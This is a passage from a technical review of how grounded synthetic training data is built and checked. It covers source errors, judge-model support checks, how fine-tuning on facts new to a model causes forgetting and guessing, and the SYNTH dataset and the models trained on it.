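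Other errors remain in training data long after the publisher has corrected them. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a legal dataset, EurlexResources, for mistakes that the European Union had officially corrected. For 1,989 of the 2,082 testable corrections (95.5%), the dataset lacked the correction and still had the wrong wording. For example, the French text of one directive required employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two.

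Many of the mistakes were minor. In a random sample of 100, 46 were serious. Leaving out changes to the scope of a provision, the category Gracia considers most debatable, reduces that number to 20. An AI model did almost all of the classifying, so these two figures are less certain than the 95.5%.

Gracia also estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79% of the papers in a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Journals retract papers for many reasons, including plagiarism, so a retracted paper isn't always false. Still, generating questions from such a collection will produce some confident answers based on discredited results.

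It is less clear how much of this reaches finished models. Gracia asked five models 59 questions for which the original and corrected texts gave different answers. The models gave neither answer in 57% of their responses, and gave the wrong one in 45% of the rest. But a separate comparison found no sign that training on the legal data had made a model favour the errors, so the wrong answers may have come from elsewhere or been guesses.

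### Choosing the facts before writing the questions

To stop a teacher model from returning to conspicuous passages, Alimaskina and colleagues assigned each question to a particular sentence and supplied the text before it only as background. Averaged over six models, the share of questions about the leftover markup fell from 85% to 53% for the Cartridges paper, from 53% to 17% for LongHealth and from 62% to 18% for QASPER. Asking for four different questions at once reduced the shares less, to 75%, 32% and 43%.

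The remaining 53% suggests that fixed targets can't replace cleaning the page, since a program that goes through every sentence may also select markup. Questions about single sentences can also miss connections between distant parts of a text. For example, a question about the gardener's tree might cover whether it lost bark, but not whether scrubbing was worth the trouble.

*Self-Foveate*, a method named after the part of the eye with the sharpest vision, tries to keep both details and connections. Li, Lu and Zhao (2025), in *Self-Foveate*, have the teacher extract three kinds of material from a text:

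- Single details, such as a minor person or a property of an object. The teacher writes a question to which the detail is the answer.
- Groups of details from different parts of the text, which the teacher has to connect in one question.
- Passages with a metaphor, exaggeration or other rhetorical device, which it turns into a question or task.

The teacher then rewrites any request that the text can't answer, using successful ones as examples. Li, Lu and Zhao fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on requests from Wikipedia passages and tested it on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model answered 49% correctly without the passages, compared with 41% for the best competing method. The requests were also more varied in wording and, by a smaller margin, in meaning.

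The ablations are harder to interpret. Leaving out any one of the three kinds of material reduced accuracy to between 26% and 34%, below the 38% of a simpler method that generates questions and answers in one step. This is surprising, and the paper doesn't explain it. Its main ablations also don't test the step most relevant to errors, which rewrites unanswerable requests.

Li, Lu and Zhao had the teacher write new answers instead of using the extracted details directly. This raised the share of answers rated highly complete from 37% to 77%, but it also added another step where the teacher could introduce false information. They acknowledge that their checks can't eliminate hallucination.

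Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, apply the idea of fixed targets to single facts. A model extracts short statements from a Wikipedia article, including entries in lists and tables, checks each against its place in the article, and writes texts or questions that must include that statement. They built this method because ordinary rewriting often omitted minor people and table entries, or reduced exact dates to years. In their test, 85.1% of the facts they looked for appeared in the generated text, compared with 73.0% and 77.0% for two methods that rewrite whole passages.

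The researchers checked facts extracted from 500 articles and found that 94.1% were accurately extracted, so about one in 17 was not, before the check against the source removed any. Because the method reuses facts, one extraction error can affect several examples.

### Support checks by a judge model

The most common safeguard is to have a judge model compare each answer with its source. A prompt in *Enoki* (2026), for instance, gives the judge a Wikipedia passage, a question and an answer, and tells it to reject answers that contradict the passage, include invented information or leave out key facts. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a software package for preparing training data, lets a builder use a different model as the judge, because models can rate their own text too highly. Patel and colleagues' filter for *FineInstructions* mainly scores relevance, so it is a weaker check.

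Giving a whole answer a single verdict can mean discarding one that is mostly good. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) instead splits a text into claims, removes the unsupported ones and has a model join the rest. In the example about scrubbing, this could remove the mention of soapy water and keep everything else. The joining step needs care because the model rewrites the text again and could drop another "may".

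Judges also make mistakes. *SAGE* (2026), a method for generating medical questions, worked better when the small teacher model was given official definitions of medical terms while writing than when it used them to check its output afterwards. Small models missed subtle contradictions. Keeping only answers that the model gives repeatedly doesn't solve this, since a model with a gap in its knowledge can repeat the same wrong answer.

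*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found moderate agreement between judges' support scores and human labels (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Filtering with these scores still reduced a student model's errors on real data, so an imperfect judge can be useful. But the task was to label opinions in student feedback, which is quite different from checking facts.

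It is also unclear how much a support check improves the student model. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues left out their check, scores on four factual benchmarks fell by only 0.03 to 0.22 points. Perhaps there were few unsupported facts to remove, or the checker missed many because the same model had extracted the facts. The benchmarks also counted correct answers, so they might not detect extra falsehoods the student had learned.

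Dataset builders who need high accuracy still have people check the examples. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand very long documents, began with 3,550 generated questions, of which 2,104 (59%) passed human verification. Some of the rest lacked support in the document, while others were ambiguous or too easy to answer without it. Checking every example by hand is feasible for a benchmark of this size, but not for a training set with a million examples.

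Even a perfect support check can't catch an error in the source. It would also reject a teacher's correction of an outdated page. With the 1970 almanac as the source, for example, it would reject the correct capital of Tanzania. A builder can have judges assess correctness instead, as *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) does with two different models. But the result then depends on the judges' own knowledge, which is likely to be least reliable on the rare subjects for which the builder wanted a source.

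### Checking one source against another

Comparing sources can reveal some errors that a support check misses. CLAIRE does this within Wikipedia, but Semnani and colleagues found that it couldn't replace human judgement. Given one contradicted fact and one consistent fact from their test set, it ranked the contradicted one as more suspicious 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with their usual tools.

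A builder has an easier task than an editor because the builder can discard a flagged fact without finding out which statement is right. In the random sample, discarding all 44 flagged facts would have removed the 23 confirmed contradictions and 21 other facts, which were 3% of the total. That loss seems acceptable if the source is large, although running such a search for millions of facts would be expensive.

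Agreement between web pages is limited evidence that a claim is correct, because websites copy from one another. Gracia found at least 124 of the corrected EU errors on web pages in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual web dataset, and 91% of these were on sites not run by the EU. A program that checks claims by counting matching pages could treat copies of an error as evidence that it is correct.

For laws, technical standards and scientific papers, it is better to look for an official correction. Gracia showed the five models the original and corrected passages side by side and asked which one applied. They chose correctly only 53% of the time, even when the prompt named the law. When each passage had its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. The label practically revealed the answer, and Gracia did not test whether it would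 help in training data.

A program can use the same information to replace or remove outdated text before the teacher reads it, so the builder doesn't have to leave that choice to the student. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that Yandex researchers excluded Russian legal acts that were no longer in force and checked the legal citations in the generated text. Most web pages, such as gardening blogs, have no official list of corrections, so the builder can only compare sources or trust the author.

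## Why correct answers can still make a model hallucinate

A training answer can be true, current and faithful to its source and still harm the student model. Suppose a page correctly states what a little-known cone snail eats, and the teacher model copies the statement accurately. If the student didn't learn this fact in pretraining, teaching it the fact in fine-tuning can have two side effects. The student may learn to answer any question about an obscure snail with a confident detail, even when it hasn't learned the answer. It may also get facts wrong that it previously got right, which is called factual forgetting.

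This adds a second trade-off to the one between variety and accuracy. A source can prevent many of the mistakes that teacher models make on narrow topics. But the student model is least likely to have learned about those topics, so a good source fills the training set with facts that are new to the student.

### Sorting facts by what a model already knows

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised the problem in a 2023 talk, before researchers had measured it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with short questions made from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?"

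They first needed to know which facts were new to the model. Their method, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), asks the pretrained model each question ten times, with a different set of four solved examples in the prompt each time. Each prompt yields one answer at temperature zero and 16 randomly sampled answers at temperature 0.5. SLiCK then categorizes the question based on all 170 answers.

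| Category | Answers at temperature zero | Random answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not needed | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

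The capital of Toledo District in Belize is Punta Gorda. The model sometimes got this right and sometimes answered "Belmopan", the capital of Belize.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned these much more slowly than the others. If training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on separate test questions was clearly lower. A simple formula fitted the results well:

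accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

This gives 44.2% for a set of known facts that the model has learned completely, and 36.4% for a set that is half known and half unknown.

The damage also reached kinds of fact that weren't in the training set. For instance, learning where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Much of the damage was the loss of facts the model had already known. A model trained only on Unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

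The evidence comes from a single model and answers of a few words, so the formula's numbers won't carry over to a chatbot trained on long, mixed responses.

### Learning to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied training questions that the model could not already answer. They argue that the model has little to connect such a question with the right answer, but can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Later, it gives that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

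The researchers tested this by training two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second model's set, they were all B or C, while the correct answers to familiar questions still included all four letters. On new questions, both models favoured the right letter when the subject was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's moved towards half B and half C.

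With open trivia questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that response to unfamiliar test questions. When they placed the same number of "I don't know" responses at random, the model used the phrase about equally often whatever the question. Dataset builders therefore have to pair refusals with the questions the student model can't answer.

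Grounded data tends to do the opposite. If a source supplies a precise answer to every obscure question, the student model gets no examples of obscure questions without one.

### FLAME's surprising result

Both of those experiments used short answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) came closer to a dataset builder's situation by training Llama 2 7B to write biographies.

The researchers chose 500 people and used five of them for worked examples. For each of the other 495, the untuned model wrote ten biographies from memory and another ten with ten Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the biographies written from memory and another on those written with the passages. Both copies wrote biographies of 183 new people without any passages, and the researchers checked the results with an automatic version of FActScore.

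| Model | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untuned, with passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on grounded biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The grounded biographies were far more accurate, but the student trained on them was slightly less accurate than the other student. It stated as many correct facts and about two more wrong ones. The 2.2-point difference is small, and Lin and colleagues give no error bars. Still, making the training answers 16 points more accurate did not make the student more accurate.

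Preference training had a much larger effect in a further experiment. It shows a model two responses to the same request and makes one more likely and the other less likely. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer grounded biographies to its own, the score fell to 23.5, with 34.9 wrong facts per biography. When both responses came from the model's own memory and they trained it to prefer the one with the higher FActScore, the score rose to 41.6.

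Lin and colleagues think the grounded text contained facts new to the model, which made it more likely to state things it hadn't learned. This fits the work of Gekhman and Kang, but Lin and colleagues did not sort the facts by familiarity. The model may also have picked up the style of the grounded biographies, which included more names and dates than it could supply accurately.

For general instruction data, they proposed a compromise. They took 3,200 human-written examples, had a model identify the 1,013 requests that called for facts, and replaced only the answers to those requests with answers from the untuned student. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on this mixture scored 49.5 on biographies, compared with 44.7 for one trained only on human answers, and followed instructions about equally well. On two other sets of factual requests, the mixture raised the score from 38.6 to 41.4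 on one and left it practically unchanged on the other.

### How much a student forgets

The most detailed study of the forgetting is by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues used SLiCK to pick 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They kept other HighlyKnown facts out of training to test whether the model would forget them. In the first pass or two through the training data, the model learned the format of the questions, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. It didn't fall this way when they trained the model without the Unknown facts, so fine-tuning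 in itself wasn't the cause.

They then tried two ways to prevent the loss. The first was to train only some of the parameters. A language model has attention layers, which carry information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store many of the facts. The second method was self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself.

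| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only, all parameters | None in the data | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, all parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Attention-only training protected the old facts by keeping the model from learning the new ones. That suits a builder who only wants to teach a style or format, but it may not work for every student model. Kaplan and colleagues report that for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all of the attention parameters wasn't restrictive enough, so they had to limit training to a single part of them.

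With self-distillation, the model learned nearly all the new facts and lost only about 2 points from the peak. The method also worked on the two larger models, which ended 2 to 3 points below the versions trained only on known facts, compared with 11 to 12 points below after ordinary fine-tuning.

Accuracy fell more on facts the models had learned less securely. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, it fell by about 21 points in the small model and 18 to 19 in the larger ones. This matters to dataset builders because a student model has probably learned many of its less common facts this insecurely.

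### The self-distillation loss

Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy. They then train on the full mixture and minimise

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_distill(θ; θ₁)

L_distill(θ; θ₁) = average over examples of (τ² / |M|) · Σⱼ KL(softmax(z₁ⱼ / τ) ‖ softmax(zⱼ / τ))

The terms are:

- θ stands for the parameters in training, and θ₁ for those of the frozen copy.
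- L_task is the usual loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the next piece of text in the example.
- zⱼ contains the model's raw scores for every possible next piece of text at position j, and z₁ⱼ contains the frozen copy's scores. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's. If the copy gives an outcome the probability p and the model gives it q, KL is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two agree.
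- M is the set of positions in the text, excluding padding, so dividing by its size gives an average per position.
- τ is the temperature, set to 0.5, which gives the likeliest candidates more weight. The factor τ² offsets the effect of the temperature on the size of the training signal.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues used 1.

Suppose the frozen copy gives "Italy" 90% and "Greece" 10% after the temperature step. If the model in training moves to 80% and 20%, the penalty is 0.04. If it moves to 50% and 50%, the penalty is 0.37. Because small shifts add little penalty, the model can still learn a new answer, while the larger penalty for big shifts discourages changes to its other preferences.

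The penalty seems to matter only for the most likely candidates. Applying it to the copy's top 76 candidates at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary of roughly 150,000. Applying it to 76 random candidates did not help preserve the old facts. Methods that instead limit how much the parameters change also did much worse, with at most 83.4% of the held-out facts still correct.

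### A test on Alpaca

Real instruction data is messier than 8,000 isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. A larger model found the examples that contained facts and wrote short questions about those facts. The researchers set some of these questions aside and measured accuracy on the 229 that the small model had known well.

Ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the peak, self-distillation 1.7 points below and attention-only training 0.9 points below, the same ranking as in the controlled test. All three drops are measured from the same peak of 86.9%, which the ordinary run reached after its third pass. That run's net loss was smaller than its drop from the peak, since it began at 82.1% and finished at 79.5%, a difference of six questions. Stopping after the third pass would have avoided the loss.

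Instruction-following improved in all three cases. The model's responses won 50.5% of comparisons against reference answers after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training, up from about 39%. The first two are practically tied, because the test used 200 requests and results typically vary by one or two points between runs.

Some of Alpaca's answers are wrong, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of facts that are both new and true, which is the case a builder with good sources would care about.

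### Habit, lack of room or interference

Why should learning about one place make a model forget another? Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations:

- **Answering habit.** Every training example rewards the model for giving an answer, so it learns to answer even without the knowledge. Any set of unknown facts should then do similar damage.
- **Capacity.** The model has limited room, and new facts push out old ones. The damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
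- **Interference.** The model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing what it has learned about one name also changes what it produces for its neighbours. New names that resemble real ones should do the most damage.

To separate these, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question format and number of facts were the same for both kinds, and the model learned both completely.

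Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by almost 40 points when the labels resembled names, but by about 4 when they were random identifiers. Limited model capacity doesn't easily explain this difference, because both sets contained the same number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues then made intermediate labels by replacing one or two pieces of a name with random ones, and trained on 10,000 facts with each type of label.

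| Label | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Fall in accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like throughout | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Similarity here means the average cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for the new names and for real cities. The closer the new names were to real ones, the more the model forgot.

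A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model represents Milan by the vector (1, 0), Bergadena by (0.8, 0.6) and an identifier by (0, 1). It scores each country by multiplying the place's vector by a table of stored associations. Training that raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 1 adds Bergadena's vector to the table's row for Greece. This also raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.8, the overlap between the two vectors. If Milan's score for Italy was only 0.5 higher than its score for Greece, the model will answer that Milan is in Greece. Training the model to place the identifier in Greece leaves Milan's score unchanged, because the identifier's vector has zero overlap with Milan's.

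Kaplan and colleagues extend this to many facts:

probability of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η · √(S/d)))

Here m is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and d is the length of the vectors. S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. The function g decreases, so a fact is less at risk when its lead is large and more at risk when many of the new facts are similar to it. This would explain why MaybeKnown facts degraded more.

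The researchers acknowledge that the formula is only a rough guide. With the similarities in the table, S would be much larger for a million random identifiers than for 10,000 name-like labels, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Perhaps part of the measured similarity is common to all labels and doesn't cause interference.

The experiment is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but weaker evidence about guessing. The model had known all the test questions well, so a new habit of answering unfamiliar questions would hardly show up. Such a habit could also be limited to questions that look like the training examples, and a random identifier doesn't look like any real place. Kang's results and these can both be right, in which case a builder has to deal with both forgetting and guessing.

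### Known facts at the end of training

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose an easier remedy that changes only the order of the data. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study. They taught a small Qwen model the facts for 2,000 of these people in extra pretraining, then used half of the 2,000 for fine-tuning and the other half for testing. The facts about the remaining 1,000 people were new to the model.

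Accuracy on the test people's birth years was 25% when all the birth years in the fine-tuning data were new, compared with 55% when they were all known. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact, which still had known examples, fell far less. A small number of new facts did more damage when the data had no known facts of the same kind. So the overall share of new facts in a dataset may be a poor guide to the risk. A builder who adds a few hundred grounded answers about snail diets to a large general dataset could still make the model less accurate about snail diets.

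The damage also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Training on one type of reasoning question about new people lowered accuracy on that type by 26 points. Accuracy fell by 17 points on questions with nearly the same wording but a different meaning, and by 7 points on questions with the same meaning but different wording. Varying the wording might therefore limit the harm, which would be a reason not to generate thousands of questions from one template.

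Dang and colleagues also found that training on new facts weakened models' attention to the person's name in the question, while training on known facts strengthened it. Their method, KnownPatch, therefore puts a small batch of known facts at the end of training. In the test, all the earlier data was new to the model. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and was higher than when the same data was in random order. Even 5% helped substantially, and the batch didn't have to include every kind of fact.

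This is easy to try because a builder only needs questions the student already answers correctly. The main tests used invented people and short training runs, but a check with real Wikidata questions gave similar results.

### The student's answers or a stronger model's

If unfamiliar text is a risk, a student model might do better when trained on its own grounded answers than on a stronger teacher's. *Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using questions about a Samsung television manual.

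Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o each wrote 416 questions with answers based on 208 sections of the manual. GPT-4o corrected both sets, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B on each. On 50 test questions, the manual supported 92.1% of the statements by the model trained on Llama's answers and 91.2% of those by the model trained on GPT-4o's. On 534 other questions, the figures were 88.8% and 89.6%, with no significant difference. Human judges found hallucinations in seven and nine out of 100 responses, respectively.

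So the stronger teacher brought no measurable benefit, but the student's own answers weren't clearly better either. To test familiarity more directly, Lewis and colleagues calculated each example's perplexity, which measures how unexpected its text is to the untuned student. They then made two sets, each half Llama's examples and half GPT-4o's. One favoured examples that were more familiar relative to the other model's version, and the other favoured less familiar ones. The student trained on the more familiar set scored 91.0%, significantly higher than the 88.3% scored by the student trained on the less familiar set.

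Memorising facts can't explain much of this effect, because the prompt included the relevant section of the manual both in training and in use. Unfamiliar phrasing or structure may have made the answers harder to learn from. GPT-4o had corrected Llama's answers, so this wasn't quite a case of a model learning from its own output.

### Where the risk is small, and how to reduce it

Grounded data is probably safest when the source stays in the prompt. If the student will have a source in its prompt when people use it, the training examples should include one too. The student then has little need to memorise the answer, as in the rewriting branch of WebR. Removing the page from the prompt but keeping its facts in the answer creates the risk of hallucination.

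The effect should also be small if the answers contain few facts, if the student model has already learned most of them in earlier training, or if training stops after a few passes. A large student trained on famous subjects is at less risk than a small one trained on obscure ones. A model trained from scratch on FineInstructions starts with no earlier knowledge to lose.

Further pretraining also carries this danger for a model that has already learned a lot. Dang and colleagues repeated their test using question-and-answer text during such pretraining. In the version with the most data, accuracy on known people's birth years was 82% when the text contained known birth years and 13% when it contained new ones.

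Outside these cases, a builder can check which facts the student already gets right. SLiCK does this well for short answers, but checking 100,000 questions would take 17 million trial answers. Filtering too strictly can also lower accuracy. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, training on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from about 16% to 5%. It seems best to remove the facts the student never gets right and keep those it sometimes gets right.

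Long answers need a different approach because one paragraph can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) compared several methods on two newer models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. One method, Evidence Rewrite, checks the student's own answers against outside evidence. Another, Recall Rewrite, keeps a claim only if the untuned student can recall it consistently. Recall Rewrite reduced hallucination the most and improved the student's refusals, while general abilities stayed largely intact. Checking claims against the student's recall was therefore more useful for reducing hallucination than checking them against outside evidence.

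A builder can also keep the unfamiliar questions and change their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set in which the model already knew half the answers. After 50 passes through the data, the model trained on the original answers got 38.8% of all test questions right and 61.2% wrong. The model trained to say "I don't know" answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it was right on about 34% of all questions and wrong on 21%. Giving slightly fewer right answers in order to give far fewer wrong ones makes sense for a medical chatbot, though perhaps not for a quiz game.

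Refusals can also teach a student to recognize when its source doesn't contain the answer. Lewis and colleagues paired 100 of their questions with the wrong section of the manual and had Llama explain that it couldn't find the information there. Judges rated 91 of the trained student's 100 responses as good, compared with 75 for the untuned model. SYNTH, a dataset built from Wikipedia articles, also includes refusals.

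Other remedies change the training instead of the data. They include early stopping, self-distillation and *PRISM* (2026), which adjusts how strongly training raises the model's confidence in words that carry facts. These methods are useful when the builder can't tell which facts are new to the model.

Dataset publishers have that problem because a small student model may lack a fact that a larger one has already learned. They can't filter for every model, but they can publish the source passage with each answer. Users can then put the passage in the prompt, or test their own student and drop the facts it hasn't already learned.

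## Models trained only on examples built from Wikipedia

A model trained from scratch has no earlier facts to forget, but all its facts have to come from its training data. Researchers at the AI company Pleias and several European universities created SYNTH, a dataset of about 78 million examples derived mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* describes the models they trained on it, which learned language, facts and instruction-following from SYNTH alone, with no web text beforehand and no fine-tuning afterwards.

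### From vital articles to training examples

Wikipedia's contributors keep a list of "vital articles", the subjects that every encyclopedia should cover. It has five levels, from 10 articles at level 1 to 50,000 at level 5. According to the release article *SYNTH* (2025), the SYNTH team started with all 50,000, then added 8,698 articles in fields such as law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps found in tests of early versions. They also used 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly recipes.

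Choosing vital articles is a more sensible way to find important subjects than LaMini-LM's filter. The team split the top 10,000 vital articles into sections and used every section, but used only the opening summaries of the other 40,000.

Each passage then went through the same steps:

1. A query model wrote a request based on the passage. This was a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on examples from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.
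2. An embedding model found the most similar other passage in the collection.
3. A reasoning model received the request and both passages, and wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer.

The pipeline did this 100 times for every passage. The main type of example contains the request, the reasoning and the answer but neither passage, so the student has to memorise the facts. Other examples keep up to ten passages in the prompt and teach the student to cite them. The training data also includes arithmetic problems, editing tasks and creative writing.

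The team had found that a single large model, prompted with rotating instructions, produced only a narrow range of phrasings and formats, so they steered the query model along six axes, choosing a random value for each.

| Axis | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Type of request | Information retrieval, problem-solving, analytical, comparative, predictive, integrative |
| Complexity | Simple, moderate, complex |
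| User | Expert, professional, informal reader |
| Expected result | Positive (80%), negative (10%), absurd (5%), ambiguous (5%) |
| Language | One of eight, with English in about 80% of the dataset |
| Style (newer examples only) | Direct, indirect, oral |

The first three axes alone give 54 equally likely combinations, and 100 random draws will include about 46 of them on average. A passage on lichens might lead to an expert's complex comparison with mosses and an informal reader's simple question about apple trees. The requests should therefore differ greatly in kind, but the axes don't control which facts they are about. Many of the 100 could still concern the same conspicuous sentence, and the team did not measure how much of each passage the requests covered.

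The second passage lets an answer connect facts from different articles. For example, a passage on lichens might come with one on cyanobacteria. The team expected the second passage to make the answers more varied but did not test its effect separately.

Repetition matters because models learn rare facts badly. *LMEnt* (2025) pretrained models of several sizes on Wikipedia alone. Larger models learned more of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks of text, but hardly any more of the rarer facts. Generating 100 examples from a passage can make its facts common, at least those the query model repeatedly selects.

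The release article claims that every factual assertion in the generated data could be traced to encyclopedic content, but neither publication reports how often the finished answers match their passages. *It's All Training* criticises EntiGraph for producing text that can include claims missing from the source, though Yang measured how often that happened.

### Why a fifth of the examples need a different kind of answer

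If every request in SYNTH had a confident, well-sourced answer, the student would learn to guess when it lacked the knowledge. To prevent this, the team made 20% of the requests negative, absurd or ambiguous, and answered them with refusals, corrections of the request or hedged replies. For the passage on lichens, a negative request might be for a detail that the passage doesn't contain. An absurd one might be "When do lichens shed their leaves?", and an ambiguous one "How old do they get?"

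The team couldn't match the refusals to gaps in the student model's knowledge, as Kang and colleagues did, because the student didn't exist yet. The pipeline instead used the passage as a guide, which is imperfect because a detail missing from the passage may appear in another article that the student does learn.

The reasoning also contains symbols that mark individual claims as certain or uncertain. In the three larger models, descriptions were less accurate when uncertain marks outnumbered certain ones. For the largest model, the average share of supported claims was 41% in these cases and 50% when certain marks were more common. In the smallest model, the marks were unrelated to accuracy.

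### Supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims

To measure accuracy, the team asked each model "What do you know about…?" for 500 of the seed articles. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split each reply into single claims and compared them with Wikipedia. It labelled a claim supported (S) if the text backed it, contradicted (C) if the text conflicted with it, and inconclusive (I) if the text did neither. This gives two scores:

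precision = S / (S + C)

stricter score = S / (S + C + I)

Suppose a model replies that Scipio Africanus was a Roman general, defeated Hannibal at Zama, died in 150 BC and hated figs. The article supports the first two claims and contradicts the third, because he died in 183 BC. The fourth is inconclusive. Precision is 2/3, or 67%, and the stricter score is 2/4, or 50%. If the model adds three more dislikes that the article doesn't mention, precision stays at 67% but the stricter score falls to 2/7, or 29%.

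Neither score rewards completeness. An answer that said only "Scipio was a Roman general" would get 100% on both. The SYNTH team based their test on FActScore, and Min and colleagues similarly warned that a model can raise its FActScore by stating fewer facts or refusing too often.

The team calculated precision over all the claims together. For the stricter score, they scored each article separately and took the average.

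| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Precision | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monad (SYNTH) | 56M | 180 billion | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360M | 4 trillion | 61.8% | 26.6% |
| Baguettotron-350M (SYNTH) | 321M | 200 billion | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| Baguettotron-600M (SYNTH) | 594M | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
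| OLMoE | 7B (1B active) | 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 16B (2.8B active) | 2 trillion | 82.9% | 38.3% |
| Baguettotron-MoE (SYNTH) | 13B (1B active) | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |

The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

Baguettotron-600M beat Qwen3-0.6B by 10 points on the stricter score, although Qwen had trained on over 200 times as many tokens. It also beat Phi-4-mini, which is about six times its size. *It's All Training* isn't quite right to claim the lead on both scores in every size group, because Baguettotron-MoE was about a point behind the other two mixture-of-experts models on precision, though that gap is within the margin of error.

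The comparison on the stricter score also favours the SYNTH models. For these 500 articles, the judge checked claims against the seed passages, and many articles had only the opening summary as a seed passage. If Qwen correctly stated something from further down the article, the judge would have had to label it inconclusive. The SYNTH models were less likely to have this problem because they had learned from the same passages.

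### Compared with plain Wikipedia

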